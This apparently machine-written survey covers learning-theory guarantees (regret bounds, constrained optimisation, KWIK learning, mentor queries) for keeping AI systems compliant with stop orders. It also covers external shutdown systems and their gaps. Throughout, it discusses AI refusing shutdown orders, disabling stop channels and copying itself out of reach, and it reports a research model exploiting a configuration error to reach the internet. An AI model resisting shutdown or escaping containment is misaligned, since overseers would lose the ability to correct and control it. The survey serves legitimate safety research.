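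Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, show that no method can make regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, even if m is 1 and the learner sees the loss of every action. In their construction, the loss in each round depends on how good the previous action was and includes a penalty for switching actions, so seeing every current loss reveals nothing about the actions the learner didn't take in the previous round. The result concerns how fast regret grows, since the lower bound itself is only about 1 after a million rounds.

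### What an overseer would have to forget

An overseer with a memory of m treats the AI, after m rounds of compliance, exactly as if it had always complied. This might describe a reviewer who looks only at last week's logs, but not someone who cancels a project after one serious refusal, or who retrains the AI and keeps the new version.

The limit also applies to everything else that affects the loss. Kim and colleagues call their version "bounded influence", which includes hidden effects such as changes an agent made to a file long ago. A permanent shutdown violates this limit, because one round determines all the later ones. An AI that has copied itself to a computer its operators can't reach also violates it, even if the operators forget the incident.

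Even if both sides have short memories, low regret may not be possible. Suppose an overseer trusts the AI only if she trusted it in the previous round and it complied. After one refusal she withdraws her trust, and in every later round she withholds it again because she didn't trust the AI the round before. She remembers only one round, but her own actions carry the effect of the refusal forward. Liu and colleagues prove that players who pass on information in this way can make low regret impossible even with a memory of one round.

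Some regret guarantees apply to players whose reactions to old events fade exponentially, at a rate set by a number γ. For two players, one efficient algorithm requires γ to be at most 1/8. The probability that a player takes any given action can then differ by a factor of at most 8/7 between any two histories. An overseer who distrusts a perfectly compliant AI 10% of the time could distrust one that always refuses at most 11.4% of the time, so this guarantee covers only overseers who barely react. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions, but it requires the overseer to change her strategy slowly and to take every action with at least some fixed probability, whatever has happened.

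### Overseers with predictable reactions

Better rates are possible if the opponent follows a fixed rule that the learner can discover. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games with many episodes, where the learner chooses a policy for each episode and the opponent responds to it. If the opponent always best responds to the current policy, the benchmark in policy regret is the learner's Stackelberg value, which also limited how much learners could be manipulated under swap regret.

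Even if the opponent follows a fixed rule, the learner may have to try every policy if the opponent's responses to different policies can be unrelated. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2^100 policies, more than 10^30. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and obtain policy regret that grows like √T. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) limit, because the adversary in the proof of that limit can change its losses from round to round.

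*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which neither side fully observes the situation. The algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of episodes and ignores the first few, during which the opponent adjusts. The maximum length doubles from one stretch to the next, but the algorithm ends a stretch early if the results contradict its current model of the opponent. The guarantee also holds for an opponent with unlimited memory if the influence of old episodes fades geometrically.

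These assumptions exclude some reasonable overseers. An overseer who shuts a system down once its chance of refusing exceeds 1% responds very differently to 0.99% and 1.01%, so her reactions don't vary smoothly with the AI's policy. Both papers also restart the game each episode, so an AI that escaped control in one episode would be back under control in the next.

Two recent papers apply policy regret to language-model agents that retain their history. Kim and colleagues analyze a rule that keeps its current configuration with probability e^(−η × loss) after each round, so it seldom switches. With two configurations, m = 10 and a million rounds, it switches at most about 260 times in expectation, and its policy regret is at most about 5,300, compared with 87,000 for the block method. But after every round, the rule requires the loss each configuration would have had if the agent had used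 it from the start. A developer could measure these losses in a coding environment by running parallel copies of it, but would need a second set of operators to learn how operators would have treated an AI that had never refused.

In *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study agents that write lessons from past tasks into memory, and also compare each procedure on its own history. They checked their 13 results in the proof assistant Lean. Their regret bound grows more slowly than the number of tasks only under several conditions. For example, if each change of policy has a lasting cost, the agent must keep each policy for longer as the number of tasks grows. The Lean proofs establish that the guarantee follows from these conditions, but a developer still has to show that a given agent meets them.

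### The Heaven or Hell problem

Irreversible mistakes can make low regret impossible even if nobody reacts to the learner. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven and hell". An agent has two actions. One puts it permanently in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other puts it permanently in a state with no reward. If each action is equally likely to be the good one, no algorithm can have an expected regret below T/2 over T steps, even if the agent knows everything else about the problem.

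*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and uses it to classify research on learning. An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. Useful guarantees therefore need an extra assumption, and the paper divides these assumptions into three families: errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help.

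Most of the literature assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, either because it is reset regularly or because it can get from any state to any other, so that no state is a trap. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that regret that grows more slowly than the number of time steps is impossible in general environments but possible if the agent can recover. Without that assumption, an agent that is certain to learn the best behavior in the long run must explore every trap, because any of them might lead to a large reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that weighs the risks by its beliefs may instead stop exploring at some point.

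Even a small constant risk per step makes an irreversible failure almost certain eventually. An agent with a 0.01% chance of such a failure at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and practically none of surviving a million. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which studies robots that learn without resets, contrasts this with an agent that starts afresh at regular intervals. With a reset every 1,000 steps, the chance of failure is about 9.5% per interval, and a failure affects only the rest of that interval. Without resets, the agent can survive indefinitely only if the risk falls so quickly that its sum over all future steps is finite. Resets help only if they undo the damage, and returning a robot to its starting position doesn't repair something it has broken outside the laboratory.

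Plaut and colleagues include a less obvious approach in this family. It allows catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as possible afterwards, and it compares the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reached. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. The AI that disabled its stop channel had zero external regret for the same reason.

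A designer may know in advance which actions are catastrophic, or may be able to give the agent a policy that is certainly safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some work that relies on such knowledge also needs regular resets and an agent that can observe how unsafe its actions were. Plaut's abstaining learner needs no resets, because it can always decline to act. A designer often knows that obeying a stop order is easier to reverse than ignoring it, since someone can usually switch the AI back on. But stopping a surgical robot mid-operation could also do permanent harm.

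The agent can also ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, so that it learns which actions are dangerous without trying them. A stop order already provides some of this help, because the AI learns from it that a person expects harm if it continues. Without the order, the AI could discover that harm only by continuing.

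## Guarantees for correction rounds and for every single round

The AI can tell from a stop order, before it acts, that the round is one of the few that matter for human control. A designer can therefore ask for a regret bound on those rounds alone.

### Regret on the stop-order rounds

The simplest method is to run two copies of Hedge, one for ordinary rounds and one for rounds with a stop order. In the running example, the second copy makes only 50 decisions, so the square-root bound on its regret is √(50 × ln 2 / 2), or about 4.2, instead of 589. The AI therefore refuses at most about four of its 50 stop orders in expectation. This bound uses a learning rate of 0.33 instead of 0.0024, and at that rate the AI actually refuses about 2.3 orders, down from 24.3.

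Measuring regret separately over the stop-order rounds also prevents good work in other rounds from offsetting refusals. An advantage of 0.001 per round over an older system could offset 1,000 refusals over the whole run, but it adds up to only 0.05 over the 50 stop-order rounds.

A designer may want such a bound for several overlapping groups of rounds, such as all stop orders, all orders from one operator, and all orders that passed an authentication check. Freund, Schapire and colleagues introduced a method in which each expert may abstain in some rounds (*Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize*, 1997). For this problem, each expert is a group paired with an action, such as "comply with authenticated orders".

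1. In each round, wake the experts whose group includes that round.
2. Pick an action as Hedge does, using only the weights of the experts that are awake.
3. Reduce those weights according to each expert's loss, then scale them all up so that their sum is the same as before the round.
4. Leave the weights of the sleeping experts alone.

The total weight never changes, and an expert gains weight when it does better than the learner. Because no expert's weight can exceed the total, no expert can beat the learner by much over the rounds in which it is awake. With K experts and a learning rate suited to groups of 50 rounds, regret in any such group is at most √(50 ln K / 2). With two actions, the bound is 8.7 for ten groups (K = 20) and 13.8 for 1,000 groups (K = 2,000).

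This helps with the AI that received 50 forged orders in testing and then refused about 49.5 of 50 genuine ones. If an authentication check separates the two groups, the limit on refused genuine orders is 8.7, because correct refusals of forged orders no longer offset wrong refusals of genuine ones.

Dividing the rounds into very fine groups makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. If each of the 50 orders belonged to a new category with its own learner, every learner would be making its first decision, and the AI would refuse 25 orders in expectation. The first order to stop a new kind of activity may also be the most important one. A regret bound on stop-order rounds also doesn't rule out an AI that uses one refusal to prevent later orders, because regret compares losses only in the rounds that happened.

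### Constraints over the long run

A designer can also take refusals out of the loss and treat compliance as a constraint. In constrained online convex optimization, the learner picks a point x_t in each round and then sees a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t. The point satisfies the constraint if g_t(x_t) ≤ 0. The designer wants low regret on the losses and low total violation of the constraints.

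Researchers measure the total in two ways:

- with cancellation: g_1(x_1) + … + g_T(x_T)
- without cancellation: max(g_1(x_1), 0) + … + max(g_T(x_T), 0)

Suppose a robot arm must move no faster than 1 meter per second, and it moves at 0.9 in 99 rounds and at 10.9 in one. With cancellation, its total violation is zero, because the slow rounds have 9.9 of slack in total, which offsets the excess in the fast round. Without cancellation, the total is 9.9. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) calls the total without cancellation hard constraint violation and notes that it is the stronger measure.

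Even the hard measure gives one violation of 9.9 the same weight as 99 violations of 0.1. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, therefore add up the squares of the violations. The single large violation then counts for about 98, and the 99 small ones together count for about 1. A limit on the sum of squares also limits the violation in each round, because no single violation can exceed the square root of that sum.

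The possible guarantees also depend on the comparator. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) traces this field to an impossibility result that Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. If the comparator only has to satisfy the constraint over the whole run, no learner can guarantee that both regret and total violation grow more slowly than T. Most later work assumes that some fixed choice satisfies the constraint in every round, and compares the learner with the best such choice. Always complying with valid stop orders is a fixed choice of this kind.

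Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026) review the progress since then in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier*. In 2022, Guo and colleagues kept regret to order √T and hard violation to order T^(3/4). In 2024, Sinha and Vaze reduced the violation to order √T log T by adding the violations so far to the current loss and running ordinary gradient descent on the result. In 2025, they found an algorithm that lowers violation further but increases regret.

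The best current algorithm is a different one by Vaze and Sinha, called OGD+Projection:

1. Choose x_t, then observe f_t and g_t.
2. From x_t, take a step in the direction that lowers f_t fastest, with a step size that shrinks like 1/√t.
3. If the new point violates any constraint seen so far, move it to the nearest point that satisfies all of them, and use that point in the next round.

The table leaves out constants and factors that depend on the dimension d, the number of values the learner sets in each round.

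| Algorithm | Regret | Hard violation | Violation at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | √T | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | √T | √T log T | 13,800 |
| OGD+Projection, any d | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| OGD+Projection, d = 2 | √T | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Sinha and Vaze, 2025, one setting | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | 32 |

The algorithm in the last row has a regret of about 32,000 and needs on the order of T^d calculations per round, which is a trillion for a million rounds and two dimensions.

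*Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, July 2026) credits the result for any d to 2026 work by Sarkar and Sinha. It also proves that the algorithm's worst-case violation grows at least as fast as T^((d−1)/(2d)), which is T^(1/4) in two dimensions and approaches √T as the number of dimensions rises. This bound rules out the three researchers' March conjecture that violation stays constant in two dimensions. Another algorithm might still do better, since the best lower bound they cite for all algorithms with regret of order √T doesn't grow with T.

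In one dimension, OGD+Projection keeps the total violation bounded by a constant. The points that satisfy every constraint so far form an interval, and the learner always starts a round inside it. If a new constraint leaves the learner's point outside the allowed region by some distance, it shortens the interval by at least that distance. The distances therefore can't add up to more than the interval's original length.

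In the running example, x is the AI's probability of refusing a stop order. It ranges from 0 to 1, so the AI refuses at most one order in expectation. After the first order only x = 0 remains, and the AI never refuses again. The limit of one is slightly better than the small-loss bound's limit of 1.1, and the guarantee is safer because the AI treats one violation as proof that refusing is permanently forbidden. If some orders are mistaken, the designer has to decide whether they count as constraints. If they do, the AI obeys them forever as well.

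Even that one refusal is unnecessary. In the model, the learner discovers each constraint only after acting, as when an operator objects to something the AI has already done, but a stop order arrives before the AI acts.

For an AI whose behavior depends on many numbers and whose constraints are not known in advance, a violation bound of order √T is still only an average guarantee. A limit of 1,000 after a million rounds would allow the AI to refuse all 50 orders, and the limit would grow to 10,000 after a hundred million rounds. If the constraints are random, the limit may also hold only in expectation. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a matching high-probability bound for independent random constraints as an open problem. Converting the limit with Markov's inequality multiplies it by 100 for 99% confidence. Researchers would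 like a factor that grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 4.6 here.

### Constraints in every round

Another approach lets the learner depart from a known safe action only when the data justify it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a learner that knows the average reward of its default action. At every point in the run, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned, with high probability. The learner tries another action only if the total would stay at or above this limit even under the worst result consistent with its data. Otherwise, it uses the default.

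If the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%, the learner must use the default nine times before it can risk one round that might earn nothing. With α at 1%, it must use the default 99 times first.

This constraint must hold at every moment, but it applies to the total so far, so high earnings in early rounds can make up for low earnings later. After 900,000 rounds with the default, the learner could earn nothing for the next 100,000 and still meet the 10% limit. Similarly, an AI that complied with its early stop orders could refuse all the later ones without violating the constraint.

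*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), removes this credit by applying the limit to each action separately. Suppose a robot picks a speed x between 0 and 1, and the expected strain on its load is θx for some unknown θ. The strain must not exceed 1 in expectation in any round. The designer knows that θ is at most 4, so speeds up to 0.25 are safe from the start. The algorithm then works as follows:

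1. For a while, pick speeds at random from those known to be safe, and measure the strain.
2. Estimate θ, with a margin of error wide enough to hold in every round of the run with high probability.
3. Treat a speed as safe only if it would meet the limit for every θ within the margin.
4. Among those speeds, pick the one that could have the highest reward, measure the strain, and return to step 2.

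Suppose θ is 1.6, so the true speed limit is 0.625. Each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot takes all its early measurements at a speed of 0.25. A margin of six standard errors is enough for a million rounds at better than 99% confidence. If the estimate is accurate, the robot may go up to 0.36 after 100 measurements and 0.58 after 10,000. It approaches the limit and, with high probability, never exceeds it.

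This guarantee needs a safe action from which the learner can also learn about other actions. A speed of 0.25 works because strain is proportional to speed. A speed of 0 would be just as safe, but the robot would learn nothing from it. The guarantee also depends on the relationship being linear and the noise being as well behaved as the designer assumed. Staying safe also means giving up some reward. Amani and colleagues' general regret bound grows like T^(2/3), and it improves to √T only if the best action leaves some slack below the limit.

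Complying with a stop order resembles the speed of 0 because it is safe but doesn't reveal what would have happened if the AI had continued. A learner that can only comply or continue, with no assumption that connects the results of the two, would therefore comply forever. The designer wants this behavior, but it isn't a result of learning.

For decisions that affect later ones, researchers use constrained Markov decision processes, in which each policy has an expected reward and an expected cost over an episode, and the expected cost must stay below a limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the designer knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs, and it follows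 the safe policy until these estimates are good enough. With high probability, the policy used in every episode stays within the limit, and regret grows like the square root of the number of episodes.

A learner with "zero violation" can still refuse orders. If the limit is 0.01 expected refusals per episode, a learner that never exceeds it could still refuse ten orders in expectation over 1,000 episodes. The designer can't fix this by setting the limit to zero, because the regret bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the expected refusals of a policy that always complies. That policy never refuses, so the gap equals the limit, and the bound becomes useless as the limit approaches zero.

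### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed the KWIK ("knows what it knows") model of learning. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or outputs "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the run must be accurate to within ε. A KWIK bound limits the number of times the learner outputs "I don't know".

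The simplest algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and predicts only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the correct answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 candidate policies for when to obey an order, it makes no mistakes but may output "I don't know" 999 times. The majority rule described earlier always makes a prediction, with up to nine mistakes on the same policies.

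Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study the cases between these extremes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Suppose the designer of the 1,000-policy learner can accept one mistake. The learner could follow the majority if at most 31 policies disagree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" before the mistake eliminates at least 32 policies, so there can be at most 30 of them. The mistake leaves at most 31 policies, and the learner needs at most 30 more "I don't know" answers to identify the right one. Accepting one mistake therefore lowers the limit on "I don't know" answers from 999 to 60. A designer should still prefer the limit of 999 with no mistakes if the one mistake could be a catastrophic refusal.

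A learner needs more observations to reach the same confidence when outcomes are noisy. Under the standard bound, a learner estimating a single unknown probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence may output "I don't know" about 1,060 times. A system that receives only 50 stop orders would never make a prediction.

Only the AI's behavior when it doesn't know then matters, and the KWIK model leaves this to the designer. Plaut's abstaining learner has a safe default built in, since it may decline to act in any round. The obvious default for a stop order is to stop.

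### Compliance as a rule

The per-round methods protect the learner while it finds out which other actions are safe. In most cases, the designer already knows a safe action for a stop order, so the AI doesn't need to learn one. The designer can write the rule "if there is a stop order, comply" and let Hedge or any other algorithm handle the other 999,950 rounds. A system that follows the rule refuses none of the 50 orders, whatever its regret.

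An AI that follows the rule also obeys mistaken orders. Where stopping is itself dangerous, the designer would need to provide a safe way to stop. It is harder to establish that the system will follow the rule at all. A regret bound follows from the learning algorithm, but the rule's reliability depends on what enforces it, which may be the AI's own objective or a mechanism outside the AI.

### Ranking deference above the task

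Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds the rule into the objective. The AI has five separate utility functions, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The order is lexicographic, meaning that a lower priority counts only when the higher ones are equal. Nayebi implements it as a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough to have the same effect.

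For example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and an irreversible action incurs at least half of the maximum penalty. The AI scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts at once, a difference of 20 after weighting. By acting at once, it could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, a total of 19, so it waits whatever the task is worth within that range.

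This removes the dependence on the human's skill that weakened the original off-switch game. In that game, an AI that was 95% sure of its action would not defer to a human who errs 10% of the time. Nayebi's AI would still wait, at an expected loss of 1.1. Because the result holds whatever each side knows, it also rules out a problem in the game by Garber and colleagues, where giving the human more information could make the AI wait less often.

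The proof shows that the AI will wait and let the human decide. Nayebi's game has a rule that the system shuts down if either player chooses "off", so once the AI has asked, it can't refuse in the running example's sense of continuing despite an order. Something other than the proof has to make the shutdown happen.

Waiting for approval also creates a lot of work for humans. The deference score penalizes the AI for acting without approval in any round, even when nobody wants to stop it. In the running example, a human would have to approve 999,950 ordinary actions to keep control over the other 50.

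Nayebi extends the single-round theorem to an AI that learns its utility functions imperfectly. The probability that the AI fails by acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible is then at most a constant times the combined error. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so keeping the limit below 1% requires a combined error below about 0.003, on a utility that can range from −30 to 17.

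The abstract describes this error as a mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every possible situation. A mean-squared error can be small even when the learned utility is badly wrong in rare situations. For example, if the utility is off by 20 in the 50 stop-order rounds, enough to erase the whole reward for deferring, and exactly right in the others, its mean-squared error over a million rounds is only 0.02.

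The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total utility possible in a round, where γ is the discount factor. One of the margins is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the largest total is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an AI values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, whereas Overman and Bayati's gridworld used a discount factor of 0.99.

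The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, the theorem multiplies the error by about 1.1 billion for a run of ten rounds. A failure in the tenth round barely changes the heavily discounted total, so an AI that is almost optimal by that measure could still often fail in that round. The theorem therefore offers no useful guarantee for a million rounds.

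Nayebi regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning and suggests a measurable signal for each utility function, such as the probability a language model assigns to a token that ends its output. Nayebi says the signals for honesty and caution work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens but need richer training data for agents that work for hours. An attacker might also overwrite the AI's objective. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every modified AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a system that passes could still fail at the next step.

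### Stopping the system from outside

An AI company can also build a way to stop a model that doesn't depend on the model's goals. In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that tracks the jobs in which its research models run and can stop them. *Control Room* reports that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the broader plan, which also includes monitoring, isolated computing environments and safety reviews.

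The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, explains how a stop works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is working to shorten, comes from a cache of recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

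This has a clear advantage over a regret bound because it doesn't depend on whether the model has learned to comply or what it would gain by refusing. The model can't continue the job without new output. The limit also applies to each stop separately, so complying with earlier orders doesn't give the AI extra time after later ones. At one decision per second, it could continue for at most 35 rounds after an order, or 1,750 rounds over all 50 orders.

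But 35 rounds may be enough for an irreversible action, and a system that runs 1,000 agents in parallel would go through 35,000. The count also starts only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so if it takes ten minutes to notice the problem, the 35 seconds hardly matter. A program that the model has already started on another computer could keep running after the model stops producing output.

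Control Room also covers only part of what OpenAI runs. According to 凤凰网, it applies to all research jobs with frontier models and is expanding to other research, while OpenAI's public services use a separate system for taking models offline. Neither system could stop a copy of a model on a computer outside OpenAI's control.

OpenAI has reason to take these gaps seriously. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, monitors found that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments cannot be breached.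 An earlier alert had also failed to trigger the expected stop, according to Olivier (2026) in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, an article on a French technology site.

An outside stop therefore needs its own evidence that it works, which a theorem about learning can't provide. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

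A developer can use both designs, and they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a model ignores 2% of stop orders and the outside stop fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen together for one order in 5,000, and the chance of at least one complete failure in 50 orders is about 1%. But a model that ignores orders might also try to disable the outside stop. If every failure of the outside stop coincided with a refusal, one order in 100 would fail completely, and the chance over 50 orders could reach 40% to 50%.

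An outside stop helps only if somebody decides to use it. If people and monitors notice 50 of 60 dangerous situations, even a perfect switch won't stop the other ten. Nayebi's AI would have asked for approval in all 60, but also in the other 999,940 rounds.

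## Asking a mentor for help

Nayebi's AI would ask for approval in every round. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study an AI that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds. They want its extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, to tend to zero.

### Multiplying the chances

In each round, the AI sees a situation, which it represents as a list of n numbers. It then either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. These chances multiply, so an AI with a 99.9% chance in each of 50 rounds has about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

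Regret in this model is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the AI's. If the mentor's chance is 99% and the AI's is 90%, the regret is about 0.095. A regret of R means that the AI's chance is e^(−R) times the mentor's.

Ordinary no-regret learning is much too weak for this purpose. Suppose the AI adds a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. The risk per round tends to zero as T grows, but with a million rounds it is 0.001, and the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−1000). To keep the total below 1%, the added risk would have to average about one in 100 million per round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret tends to zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

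Plaut and colleagues explain that regret is lower for a longer planned run because the designer makes the algorithm more cautious from the first round, not because regret falls during the run. If the mentor never errs, each round can only add to the regret.

The AI never sees its payoffs. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody doesn't find out how likely a crash was, and the AI likewise observes only whether a catastrophe happened. Everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to situations in which it didn't ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their assumption local generalization. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in x by at most

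L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L. In their example, if a doctor says it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart.

### Why rare questions can fail

Even with this assumption, an AI that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove this with situations that are random numbers between 0 and 1:

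1. Divide the range into f equal sections.
2. In each section, flip a coin to decide which of two actions is safe. The safe action carries no risk.
3. Let the risk of the other action rise from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle, which is as steep as local generalization allows.

The mentor always knows the safe action, but an answer in one section gives the AI no information about the others. If the AI has never asked in a section, it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

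The number of sections has to be large enough that the AI can't ask about most of them, but not so large that a wrong guess is nearly harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell set it to the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of queries. For a million rounds, 10,000 queries and L = 1, that gives 100,000 sections. The AI has an answer for at most 10% of them, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of one in 400,000. The chance of a catastrophe over all rounds is about 68%. It rises to about 98% with 100 times as many rounds and ten times as many queries. The mentor would have had no catastrophe in either case.

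The mentor's behavior in this example has no pattern to learn. The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that isn't too rich. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "stop if the risk score is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule stops at a lower score and continues at a higher one. In the example above, the VC dimension is 100,000.

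### Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations

The algorithm combines Hedge with a check on whether the current situation resembles an earlier one. The designer first replaces the set of possible mentor policies with a finite list that approximates it, and picks a small number ε. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Let Hedge pick a policy from the list.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
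3. Look for an earlier situation, within a distance of ε^(1/n), in which the AI asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the action that the picked policy now recommends.
4. If there is none, ask the mentor, do what the mentor would do, and add the situation and the answer to the record.
5. If there is one, take the recommended action.

Hedge keeps the number of times the AI differs from the mentor to the order of Tε times a logarithm. The familiarity test lets the AI take an action without asking only if the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most ε^(1/n) away, so each difference adds at most L × ε^(1/n) to the risk. Total regret is therefore of order Tε × ε^(1/n), again times a logarithm.

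The AI asks for help when a situation is at least ε^(1/n) away from every recorded one, and only about 1/ε such situations fit into the space. It also asks in a familiar situation if Hedge recommends an action the mentor has never taken there, so recorded situations can lie closer together than ε^(1/n). If the mentor again rejects that action, Hedge was wrong, so the limit on Hedge's mistakes also limits these extra questions.

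A smaller ε makes the AI safer, but the AI then asks the mentor for help more often. With the best choice of ε, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the values for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

| Numbers describing a situation, n | Bound on regret | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, as a share of the mentor's | Queries |
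|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | at least 87% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.87 | at least 42% | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 | at least 15% | 370,000 |
| 5 | 3.9 | at least 2% | 530,000 |
| 10 | 7.2 | at least 0.08% | 720,000 |

When one number describes the AI's situation, the guarantee is meaningful, but at one round per second the mentor would have to answer a question every ten seconds, day and night, for 11 and a half days. With ten numbers, the bound is practically meaningless, even though the AI asks in 72% of rounds. The bound gets worse until the run is over a billion rounds long, and it falls back to 0.14 only after about 10⁶³ rounds. Any realistic description of an AI's situation takes far more than ten numbers.

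The AI must also track every policy on the list, which takes a lot of computation. For a set with a VC dimension of 5 and the ε used for the first row, the list could contain 10²⁸ policies. The theorem for a finite VC dimension also requires that no small group of situations is much more likely than it would be if situations were spread evenly. Another version drops that condition and lets an adversary choose the situations, but it restricts the policies more tightly, and even the simple cutoff rules don't meet that restriction.

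The guarantee for stop orders can be much better than the table suggests. Suppose one of the n numbers is 1 if there is a stop order and 0 if there isn't. Every ordinary round is then at least 1 away from every round with an order, which is more than ε^(1/n) for any n. If the mentor always complies, the record contains no order that the mentor ignored. The AI therefore can't continue after an order without first asking the mentor, who will tell it to comply. It refuses none of the 50 orders and asks at most 50 questions about them, whereas Hedge alone refuses the first order half the time.

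This follows from the familiarity test whether or not Hedge has learned anything, but it depends on how the designer represents the stop order. With ten numbers, the test treats situations up to 0.27 apart as familiar. If the stop order were one sentence in a long document and changed the AI's representation of the situation by only 0.1, the AI could match the situation to an ordinary round and carry on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the AI can measure these distances correctly, and they leave open whether existing methods for detecting unusual inputs do so. They prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even if the mentor's policy is simple.

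The approach resembles KWIK learning, except that the mentor decides what to do when the AI doesn't know.

### Environments with no way back

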